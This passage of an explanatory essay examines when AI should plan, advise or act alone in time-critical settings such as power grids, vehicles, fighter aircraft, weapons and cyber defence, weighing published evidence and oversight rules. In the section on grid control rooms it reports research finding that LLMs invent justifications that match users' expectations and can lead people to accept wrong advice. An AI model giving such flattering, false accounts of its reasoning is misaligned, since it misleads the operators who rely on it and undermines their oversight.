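If conditions change too much for one set of rules to last, an LLM could revise the rules during operation, provided that nothing has to wait for it. Zakerian tried this in *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (August 2026) for autonomous vehicles that send computing tasks, such as obstacle detection, to nearby servers. A fixed procedure takes the tasks in groups of 40, puts the safety-critical ones first, in order of deadline, and gives each task to the server that can finish it soonest. An LLM can adjust the procedure's settings once per group.

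The LLM calls took 3.0 seconds on average, and 5 per cent took longer than about 4.3 seconds. That is far too slow for deciding where each task should go. With realistic traffic, a reply would arrive too late even for the group of tasks it was meant for. The procedure therefore never waits for a reply. If none has arrived, it uses the last settings or a default.

In simulation, the fixed procedure completed 90.2 per cent of safety-critical tasks on time, and the LLM added nothing while the load was steady. During a sudden surge of urgent tasks, the LLM raised the on-time share from 75.7 to 76.3 per cent. This gain was statistically significant but small, given that perfect foresight would have allowed a share of about 83 per cent. When a server failed, the LLM made no significant difference.

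The trials used stored replies, and Zakerian measured the delays separately, so the gain in live use could be even smaller. The results strongly support keeping the LLM away from individual tasks, but only weakly support including it at all.

These designs differ in when the slow part works and in what acts at the critical moment.

| Design | What the slow part produces | What acts at the critical moment | When the slow part works |
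|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer robot | Routes and answers to queries | Feedback loops | During operation |
| ACAS X | A table of best actions | A table lookup, then the pilot | Before the flight |
| TORSI | Written rules | A fast AI model | Between games |
| Program distillation | A control program | Ordinary code | Before use |
| Vehicle-edge scheduler | Settings for a procedure | The fixed procedure | During operation |

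Only ACAS X and program distillation fully match the planning-only view. In the three-layer robot and the scheduler, slow reasoning keeps running during events, but the fast part can act without it.

### Situations nobody planned for

The N-1 rule guarantees that a grid can survive one listed failure at a time. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the circumstances behind the Iberian blackout "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. That is a tenth of the longest interval European rules allow between contingency analyses, so operators had no time to make a new plan.

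ENTSO-E described the blackout as the first of its kind and attributed it to many interacting factors, much like the unforeseen combinations that worried Perrow. Still, Red Eléctrica, which was running the Spanish grid that day, has an interest in showing that the event went beyond the standard. ENTSO-E's panel recommended remedies that existing technology can provide, which suggests that better preparation could have reduced the risk.

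AI might improve preparation for grid emergencies by looking for dangerous combinations of failures. A grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million groups of three. Engineers cannot study them all in detail, but a model could pick out the ones most worth simulating in full. It would still miss some dangerous ones.

Another weakness of preparing an answer for every state, according to Gat, is that a robot often cannot tell which state it is in, especially when something unexpected has happened. ACAS X partly overcomes this by assigning probabilities to several possible states, which helps when sensors are noisy but not when the model leaves out the situation.

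Planners can also prepare for events they can't foresee by specifying a general fallback action. Alfred stopped when any obstacle came too close. Symptom-based nuclear procedures similarly let operators protect the reactor core before they understand the accident. The case for using AI only in planning is weakest when no safe state is within reach, as on a grid with rising voltage.

### Plans that go stale

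A plan that was right when someone made it can also be wrong by the time they use it. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated fires, floods and windstorms. An AI agent had to rescue valuable objects from a hazard that kept developing while the agent was thinking. The best LLM that replanned at every step saved 25 per cent of the objects' value, while an agent that asked an LLM for an ordered list of objects and then worked through it saved 40 per cent.

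Part of that gain probably came from extra training. The list-making LLM had been trained on 1,000 expert examples, and the same training raised the step-by-step LLM from 25 to 35 per cent. The list also made the agent rigid, and in one fire it neglected nearby objects. When a second LLM process checked the agent's actions in the background, the result rose to 44 per cent.

The agent also computes a single score for how stale its list has become, based on the time since the list was made, its own movement, and changes in the objects and the hazard. It makes a new list when the score reaches a threshold. This works only for changes the agent can observe.

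Replanning must take less time than a plan stays valid. Let *R* be the longest time needed to observe the situation, compute a plan, check it and put it into use. Let *V* be the time the plan remains valid, counted from the observation. If *R* is longer than *V*, a plan can expire before it is put into use.

Continuous cover is more demanding, because each plan has to last until the next one is ready. If the planner starts a new plan every *I* seconds, the condition is

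*V > R + I*

If a planner starts each plan only after finishing the last one, *I = R*, so its plans must stay valid for more than *2R*. If the vehicle scheduler's LLM worked this way and took 4.3 seconds each time, its settings would have to suit the traffic for more than 8.6 seconds. Some calls take longer, so the true requirement is higher.

Suppose the grid analysis that runs every 15 minutes takes 2 minutes to finish. Its results must then stay valid for 17 minutes. They may on a quiet day, but in a cascade each lost generator creates a new situation, and *V* may fall to seconds. The regulation allows for a gap, since operators need not meet the N-1 rule while they prepare and activate remedial actions. If a second failure occurs during that time, operators may have no plan for it.

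### Errors between the layers

Two layers that each follow their own logic can still give conflicting instructions and cause an accident. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS instructed one aircraft to climb while an air traffic controller told it to descend. The pilot followed the controller and collided with another aircraft, which was descending as TCAS had instructed. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that the first aircraft was descending and instructed the second to climb. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, and build the fast layer to handle cases where someone ignores its instructions.

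Information also has to travel back from the fast layer to the slow one. Gat argues that designers cannot build robot controllers that never fail, but can build ones that detect when they fail, so that the other layers can correct the failure. Without such detection, a robot that has missed a doorway may carry out the next step of a good plan in the wrong room.

An LLM adds a further risk to the handover, because its answer can be in the right format and still be bad. Zakerian restricts the LLM to a fixed set of fields, which lets the software reject a malformed reply but not an unwise setting. Pan and colleagues warn that a fast system may repeat its teacher's mistake many times before anyone intervenes, and that other systems that reuse the instructions may inherit the mistake.

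Engineers can reduce these risks by limiting the range of each setting, testing new rules on unfamiliar cases and having a person review the rules. They usually have time for all three before an event. If an LLM revises the rules during an event, every check adds to *R*, and the new rules may no longer be valid by the time a careful review is finished.

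## The case for AI advice with a human decision

When existing plans don't cover a situation, someone has to choose an action quickly. Supporters of AI advice want AI to help with that choice, for example by identifying the fault or ranking the possible responses, while a person decides whether to act. They expect that person to catch some of the AI's errors and to answer for the result, which is realistic only if the person has time to do more than agree.

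AI advice takes time to produce, but it may also make the person faster. Let *C* be the delay that the AI adds, *H₀* the time an operator needs without advice, and *H₁* the time the same operator needs with it. The advice speeds up the response only if

*C < H₀ − H₁*

In the distillation column example, the operator needs at least 20 minutes but has only 8.8. Waiting 30 seconds for an LLM to identify the closed valve would leave 8.3, so the advice would have to cut the operator's own time by nearly 60 per cent, and even that would leave no safety margin.

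### Why a person should decide

One reason to leave the decision to a human is accountability. After a blackout, investigators can ask an operator why she opened a breaker, and her employer can retrain her or remove her from the control room. Nobody can hold a model responsible in that way. In war, accountability is also a legal matter. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) calls people the last line of defence for ensuring that military use of AI advice complies with international humanitarian law.

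But a person can be blamed for a decision they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Accountability is therefore a reason to leave the decision to a person only if that person could realistically have decided otherwise.

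The operator may also have information that the model lacks. Suppose an AI system recommends re-energising a power line, but the operator has just heard by telephone that a repair crew is still working on it. Models also tend to fail when conditions differ from their training data. Probasco and colleagues point to models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. They add that users can easily see some of these failures but not all, so a person in charge is only a partial safeguard.

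Supporters also want to preserve operators' skills. CISA and its partners warned in their December 2025 guidance that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. Operators who still make decisions should be better prepared when the AI fails. But approving a recommendation gives them little practice in diagnosing a fault. To stay skilled, they would have to work out some problems themselves, in a simulator or before seeing the AI's answer.

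### Advice in grid control rooms

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC supported using AI to advise operators, who would have the final input. It thought asking whether operators should use AI there was unhelpful because they already do.

Control rooms already use AI, but we can infer little from that about which decisions it should inform. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two current uses of machine learning by the grid operator, which manages about 90 per cent of the electric load in Texas. One tool forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand of large, flexible customers, and the other detects unusual market prices. Neither tool opens breakers or recommends that operators open them.

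ERCOT expects machine learning to give operators recommendations that help them decide faster at critical moments, and it suggests that LLMs could offer near real-time guidance in crises such as extreme weather. But it regards LLMs as supportive tools that need expert oversight, for reasons including their limited training data on power systems, lack of safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles.

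Experts may hesitate to follow advice they don't understand, so ERCOT also describes methods for explaining a model's output. A counterfactual explanation, for example, shows how different inputs would have changed the recommendation. If a small change in one voltage reading would have reversed the recommendation, the operator knows which reading to check. But checking takes time, and an LLM's explanation of its reasoning may be false. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs invent justifications that match users' expectations, and that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

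Grid organisations have since turned to practical experience with AI. Texas RE (2026), NERC's regional body for Texas, included in the agenda for a March talk examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce their risks. At a Montreal conference the same year, the software company OATI, California's grid operator and two research organisations discussed what they had learned from using AI. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes three deployments as moving from pilot to production. OATI sells software to the industry, so its account is better evidence that companies are adopting these tools than that the tools improve decisions.

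Operators cannot make the final decision on every action on a grid. A protective relay, for example, would be useless if it waited for approval. The argument for having AI advise and a human decide can apply only to slower actions, such as changing a power station's output or switching a line before it overloads.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

In Europe, human oversight will become a legal duty for AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

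- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, it may be enough for a person to supervise the AI and be able to stop it. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the Article sets no minimum time for a person to intervene, and being able to stop the system is little use if the harm occurs before anyone can do so.

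The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The AI must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. Systems that only inform people or improve efficiency do not count.

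The draft's examples show where the Commission would draw the line, assuming the user is a critical organisation.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic without changing its management | No | It provides insights but no direct protection |
| Monitors water pressure | Yes | It is a safety component |
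| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Predicts maintenance needs of gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems still work independently |

The sewage example suggests that Article 14 can cover a system that only makes predictions for people to act on. But many advisory systems would probably fall outside it because they only provide information. A system that recommends cheaper ways to run a grid's power stations would be exempt, while one that detects dangerous conditions might not be.

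The boundary is still uncertain. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission's general test also covers AI that was not meant to protect anyone but would endanger people or property if it failed. A system that advises grid operators could meet that test if its advice were seriously wrong. The draft's chapter on infrastructure is narrower and covers only systems that perform one of the protective functions it lists.

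Developers cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person's approval. The European Commission explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, although it may help show that the AI does only a narrow or preparatory task. This rule is sensible for time-critical advice because a required approval may do little to reduce the risk.

None of these duties apply to critical infrastructure yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By then, only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared.

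### Five seconds before a lethal decision

The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, where the time for review can be extremely short. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not specify how long that judgement should take. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack.

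The minimum review time would be a default for attacks on people and on platforms such as ships. Commanders could require a longer review, for example where many civilians are nearby, or waive the minimum when operations required it. Systems that intercept incoming projectiles would be exempt, because a five-second pause could let the projectile hit its target. Some vehicles carry launchers that destroy rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds, and other systems shoot down rockets and mortar shells within seconds of radar detection.

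Americans for Responsible Innovation bases the figure on three findings:

- **About 3 seconds:** Drivers who take over from an automated car in less time cannot build even a minimal understanding of the situation.
- **About 7 seconds:** Their understanding keeps improving up to this point, after which extra time helps less.
- **About 10 seconds:** When position updates arrive this late, soldiers become significantly worse at distinguishing friends from enemies.

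The five-second delay is meant to allow some understanding without losing too much time. The evidence supports a short delay more strongly than it supports exactly five seconds. A driver who takes over a car mainly has to understand the road ahead, whereas an officer may have to judge whether a radio signal came from the ship in a satellite image. The 10-second finding concerns old position data, not a pause to think while the data stay current.

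An accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq also casts doubt on whether five seconds is enough. An American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, and the operator had less than 10 seconds between detection and impact. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that a five-second minimum might not have prevented the accident. It argues only that time to think makes a better decision possible.

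The proposal sets a minimum for the human-checking term in the response-time test. If sensing, computing and actuation take 2 seconds in total, a 5-second review brings the response to at least 7 seconds, so a commander facing a threat that leaves only 6 would need a waiver. The group admits that a mandatory delay could also put American forces at a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that attack at machine speed.

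With these exceptions, the rule would mostly apply when people already have time to decide. It could still prevent needless haste, since some deadlines result from a pace the organisation chose. But the proposal's supporters accept that machines should act alone in some cases. They disagree with those who favour autonomous action partly about how many such cases there are, and partly about whether a system that attacks people should ever be among them.

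### Conditions for military decision support

Time to think helps little if the advice is unreliable or the user does not understand it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out three conditions for AI that advises military commanders. The system needs a well-defined scope, its training data must support its conclusions, and its users must understand its limits.

A narrow scope makes a system easier to test. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a tool that works out which areas a sniper can see from a given position. They contrast it with an LLM that companies market as a general "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, suggest plans and send commands to a drone. They want developers to limit each LLM to a defined set of tested tasks, not to avoid LLMs altogether.

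Suitable data are easiest to find when physical laws govern the outcome. Engineers can predict where a missile will land because they understand its flight and can test the prediction. An uprising is much harder to predict because there have been a few hundred at most and people's intentions can't be observed directly. An enemy may also hide its forces or plant false information. Emergencies are rare in power grid data, so an AI adviser could have suitable data for daily operation but not for emergencies, when operators most want help.

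Users need both classroom and practical training. Probasco and colleagues suggest formal examinations for people whose systems support lethal decisions, and frequent reassessment of whole units because conditions change. Commanders should also be able to withdraw a system when it no longer suits the situation.

Wording can affect how users understand the advice. A display might show a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or it might state that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. Probasco and colleagues prefer the second wording because it shows users what the figure is based on. It also takes longer to read, which matters when a decision is due in seconds.

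These conditions improve the advice and the person's ability to judge it, but they do not ensure that the person has time to do so. Probasco and colleagues also define decision support to exclude direct physical control, such as guiding a missile in its final approach. Like the five-second proposal, their framework leaves some of the fastest functions outside the human decision.

### When approval becomes a formality

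Critics of pairing AI advice with a human decision object that a person with too little time will approve whatever the AI recommends. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes an imaginary naval officer whose screen shows an AI recommendation, made with 94 per cent confidence, to attack a boat. She has time to read the number but not to ask what might be wrong, and she approves the attack.

If the score is accurate, about 6 in every 100 such recommendations are wrong. An officer who sees only the score cannot tell which ones, so she has no basis for approving some and rejecting others. Another five seconds with the same screen would not help. She needs evidence she can check independently, such as the image behind the recommendation, and time to check it.

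Organisations can also weaken human review even when there is no physical deadline. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports about Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that Israel used to select targets. According to those reports, people oversaw the systems' recommendations extensively before October 2023, but stopped examining targets one by one after a policy change. A rule that a person must approve each decision offers little protection if commanders can reward speed or assign too few people to the work.

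Supporters of human decisions can reply that these are reasons to improve the review by lengthening it, training the reviewers and giving them better evidence. This is a good answer when minutes are available and the organisation is willing to use them. It fails when there is too little time for the review, however well trained the reviewer is.

For the fastest decisions, supporters can have a person decide earlier. A commander can decide in advance when a defensive system may fire, just as an engineer chooses the pressure at which a trip shuts off the heat. That person remains accountable for the rule but no longer judges each case. Supporters who accept this give up the advice view for these decisions and adopt autonomous action if AI carries out the rule, or planning only if it does not.

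A different reply is to let the machine act unless a person stops it. The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system pairs weapons with targets automatically, and human supervisors can intervene. If nobody responds in time, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that allows a veto goes ahead. Designers have to choose between these defaults by comparing the harm from failing to act with the harm from acting wrongly. Shutting off the heat to a distillation column by mistake usually just reduces production, so a veto may be acceptable there. An attack on a misidentified aircraft cannot be undone, which is a strong reason to require approval even if some real threats get through.

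## The case for letting AI act when people are too slow

If a machine has a quarter of a second to prevent harm, waiting for a person's approval guarantees that it acts too late. Supporters of autonomous action want automatic systems, including AI, to act alone in such cases. Their argument has four steps:

1. **People are too slow.** The time available is shorter than a person needs to notice the problem, decide and act.
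2. **Inaction causes harm.** Waiting does not leave the system in a safe state.
3. **The machine is competent.** Someone has measured how well it does this narrow task, including how often it acts without need.
4. **Its actions are limited.** It can do only a few things, so a mistake does limited damage.

The argument fails if any step is missing. If people are fast enough, they can decide with AI advice. If waiting is harmless, the machine can wait for approval. A fast machine of unknown competence may make mistakes before anyone can stop it. If its actions are unrestricted, a good average record puts no limit on its worst mistake. For example, a car that can only brake on its own may cause a rear-end collision, but one that can also swerve may run over a pedestrian.

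All four steps can hold for a system without AI, such as a pressure trip. Supporters of AI therefore also have to show that fixed rules could not do the job as well as AI does. For this reason, it matters which parts of a system follow rules engineers wrote and which parts learned from data.

### Automatic emergency braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) when a stationary car comes into view 30 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres a second every second, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The car covers the other 5 metres in a quarter of a second, so it must start braking within that time to avoid a crash. A driver who took a full second to brake would hit the stationary car at about 56 km/h. A system that took half a second would hit it at about 32 km/h, so even a response that comes too late to prevent the crash can reduce the injuries.

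In many current systems, a trained model finds vehicles and pedestrians in a camera image, often with help from radar, and a fixed rule applies the brakes when a collision is close enough.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by carmakers and the US road safety regulator NHTSA, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. It found that automatic emergency braking reduced crashes in which a car struck the one ahead by 49.1 per cent, and reduced such crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3 per cent.

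Cars with emergency braking may be driven more, or by more careful people. To allow for this, the study also counted control crashes, which the feature should not affect. The basic calculation is

*effectiveness = 1 − (relevant ÷ control crashes, with the feature) ÷ (relevant ÷ control crashes, without it)*

If cars with the feature had 51 relevant crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars without it had 100, the feature's effectiveness would be 49 per cent. PARTS knew only whether a car was built with the feature, not whether it was switched on, so the benefit when it is on may be larger.

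Pedestrian braking was much less effective, reducing crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 8.5 per cent. Competence at one task is thus poor evidence of competence at a related one. Competence can also improve quickly. *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, reports that 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in a test at higher speeds. Only three of the first 10 small SUVs had done so the year before.

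The PARTS study also allows a rough comparison between advice and action. Cars that only warned drivers when they left their lane had no significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5.3 per cent fewer of these crashes, and 9.2 per cent fewer with moderate or worse injuries. Some drivers may have switched the warnings off, which would make advice look less effective than it is.

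Automatic emergency brakes sometimes activate when they aren't needed. In 2023 NHTSA began investigating reports that Daimler trucks had braked for misidentified objects. By the time it opened a fuller engineering analysis, it had 347 reported incidents, 24 of them involving a crash or fire. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because faulty camera software could apply the brakes unexpectedly, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Consumer Reports counted 376 reports, including four rear-end crashes, and four injuries.

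That is about one report for every 1,120 recalled Hyundais, although many drivers probably never reported a brief, harmless stop. These harms look small compared with a halving of rear-end crashes, but they fall partly on the people in the car behind, who did not choose the system. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 showed that designers can't simply suppress every doubtful braking command.

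### Recovering a fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot may lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Earlier F-16s only warned the pilot to pull up, which could not help a pilot who had passed out. A former pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that the warnings usually came late and were sometimes false.

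The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control. It follows fixed rules and works in three stages:

1. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital map.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path and checks whether a recovery would still clear the ground.
3. At the last instant when a recovery is possible, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

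This is a form of runtime assurance, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The order makes sense because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system kept interrupting them, it could spoil an attack or cause an accident, and they would want to switch it off. The system avoids much of this problem by waiting until the last instant to act, since an alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then. Testers at Edwards Air Force Base also adjusted the path predictions and height margins to protect more flights with fewer nuisance activations.

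The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, a count that is probably more recent. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of those saved was a trainee who had lost consciousness in an F-16 and later met the test team.

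Such cases are strong evidence because it is fairly clear what would have happened otherwise. The laboratory's estimate that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents is weaker evidence, because the laboratory helped develop the system. A count of saves also leaves out the times the aircraft pulls up unnecessarily.

### Intercepting projectiles

A rocket-propelled grenade that flies at 300 metres a second covers 100 metres in a third of a second. Some armoured vehicles therefore carry a radar that tracks incoming objects, a computer that works out whether they will hit, and a launcher that destroys them. Guns that protect ships from missiles have more time, but often only a few seconds. These systems rely mainly on the physics of flight, which engineers can write as fixed rules.

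Inaction here is clearly harmful and people are too slow. The automatic systems' competence is harder to judge because most published success rates come from armed forces and manufacturers, but some mistakes are public. During the 1991 Gulf War, an automatic gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips released by the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In the Patriot accident of 2003, the battery's software classified the British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and both of the aircraft's crew members died.

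A grenade 100 metres away resembles little else on a battlefield, but a Patriot battery has to tell missiles from friendly aircraft at long range. Measurements must therefore show that it is competent at identification as well as interception. The Patriot case also shows that restricting a system to a few possible actions does not necessarily limit the damage, because one of them may be launching a missile.

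### Settling authority in advance

Even a competent system may fail to protect people if they disagree about whether to obey it. In the 2002 Überlingen collision, one crew obeyed the controller instead of the collision-avoidance system TCAS, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now tell pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it.

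The machine does not always need final authority. Drivers can usually override emergency braking, for example by pressing hard on the accelerator, and pilots can override Auto-GCAS. Allowing this is sensible where the person may know something that the sensors miss. Overriding TCAS is riskier because the other aircraft's manoeuvre depends on both crews complying. In either case, people need to know beforehand whether the person or the machine has priority, because there is too little time to decide in the seconds before a collision.

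### A learned system in continuous control

Emergency brakes and Auto-GCAS act for a few seconds and then return control, but Waymo's driverless taxis drive the whole journey, using trained models to recognise other road users and predict their movements. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, the taxis were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

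Waymo reports underlying rates of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. The human rate includes a correction for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile.

An independent analysis, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, found that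 Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

Two agreeing analyses are good evidence that a system built on learned models can control a car in real time on city streets, but they do not show how well it performs elsewhere. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Another Waymo car appeared to try to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

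On 11 November the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo reported no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and later recalled its cars (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

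The two findings are compatible because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections, which did not prevent those in November. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so miles driven by an older version may be a poor guide to the current one. Remote staff also help cars that get into difficulty, so people are partly responsible for the safety record.

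Waymo's cars do not fit the four-step argument well. People are fast enough for most driving decisions, and a car can steer, brake and accelerate, which gives it a wide range of possible actions. It can often fall back on stopping, although stopped cars can block streets, as they did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. The case for letting Waymo's cars drive themselves depends on their being safer than people, and showing that takes far more evidence than showing that a person would be too late.

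### Automated cyber defence

Cyberattacks may also move too fast for people. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. In *From manual response to machine-speed defense*, Bimonte (2026) argues that protecting public services ultimately depends on closing the gap between seeing a threat and stopping it. But the Centre also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so automatic response is not the only remedy.

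In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent that decides whether to reboot a running industrial process. They tested it on a software replica of a network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset changes the target's address and login details, which shuts the intruder out but may interrupt the process.

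An intruder in this model needs at least five actions to tamper with a tank: scan the network, scan a computer, break into it, inspect it and change the process. At one action every 30 seconds, five actions take two and a half minutes, far less than the 20 minutes engineers allow an operator to respond to a safety alarm. But the researchers chose the 30-second pace, and real attacks may be faster or slower.

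The agent learned to keep its total penalty low. A corrupted tank adds 10 points per interval, while resetting one tank adds 3 and resetting everything adds 12. A defender that looked only one interval ahead would reset a tank once the probability of corruption passed 30 per cent, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. Just above that threshold, almost 70 per cent of its resets would interrupt a healthy process. Whoever sets the penalties therefore also decides how many needless interruptions to accept.

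The best version of Le and Stadler's agent performed nearly as well against three types of attacker as an agent that could observe the intruder directly. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, notes that it relied on a model of the attacker's behavior, which a real defender may not have. Le and Stadler also did not test other networks or types of attack, and they left operational safety for future work. The agent is therefore unproven in a real plant, where a reset could be dangerous.

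The main objection to automated cyber defence is that a wrong response is itself an outage. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If 1 in 1,000 of those decisions wrongly reset something, the plant would have about three needless resets a day. Limiting them to one a year would require an error rate of about one in a million. An attacker who understood the agent could also imitate an intrusion to trigger damaging resets.

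Even a justified response can stop production. *RISK* (2026), a method for finding attacks that are detected too late for a plant to recover, describes an attack on a steam boiler at a fertiliser plant. The attack gradually used up the boiler's safety margin while every reading stayed within its limits. By the time the alarm came, the normal recovery procedure was no longer enough, and the protection system shut the boiler down, which prevented further harm but interrupted the plant's operations.

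Supporters can reply that designers should restrict what the agent may do. The agents in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) can only choose a prepared command and the computer that should run it. A list of prepared commands is easy to review, but the harm from each command depends on the target. Isolating an office computer may interrupt someone's work for an hour, whereas resetting a cooling pump's controller could cause the accident the attacker wanted. Owners could let the agent isolate office computers but give it no access to the pump controller.

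### Human control through design

All these systems act without a person's judgement at the critical moment. Santoro, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that people can still control them, because people make the most important decisions earlier, when they design the system. The essay's example is a white van that may carry explosives, which soldiers have to judge from cues such as its movements and timing. If those cues are reliable enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Leaders can then decide in advance how to balance missed threats against attacks on innocent people. During operations, people would monitor the whole system for signs that it was going wrong rather than check each decision.

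Critics object that combat is too unpredictable for a model trained on past data. Santoro answers that a stressed person with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. But if neither the model nor the person can judge the situation, it may be safest not to attack. Santoro's answer is more convincing when the target is an incoming grenade, because holding fire could also get people killed.

Santoro would extend the military's distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to the people who design, buy and deploy AI. This could avoid blaming an operator who never had a real choice, but responsibility spread over so many people may be hard to enforce.

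The main reply to the design argument is that designers control only what they can foresee and specify. The engineers of Auto-GCAS chose the rule that triggers a recovery, and they can work out what it will do over a given hill. The developers of a trained model choose its data and goals, but they have to test it to find out what it has learned. The construction-zone problem came back even though Waymo and its regulator had already responded to it in May.

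Santoro's case also applies only when operators know no more than the system does. An operator may have learned something by telephone that no designer could have built in. Watching the whole system doesn't solve this problem, because a pattern of errors appears only after several have occurred. Several errors may be tolerable when each is a needless stop on an empty road, but much less so when each is a missile launched at a friendly aircraft.

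## Does more reasoning help when the situation keeps changing?

Longer reasoning can improve an LLM's answer to a question that stays the same. In an emergency, however, the pressure or voltage keeps changing while the model works, so even a careful answer may be out of date by the time it arrives.

### When to stop reasoning

Researchers studied this trade-off long before LLMs existed. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. A longer analysis is more likely to be correct, but the time available varies from object to object.

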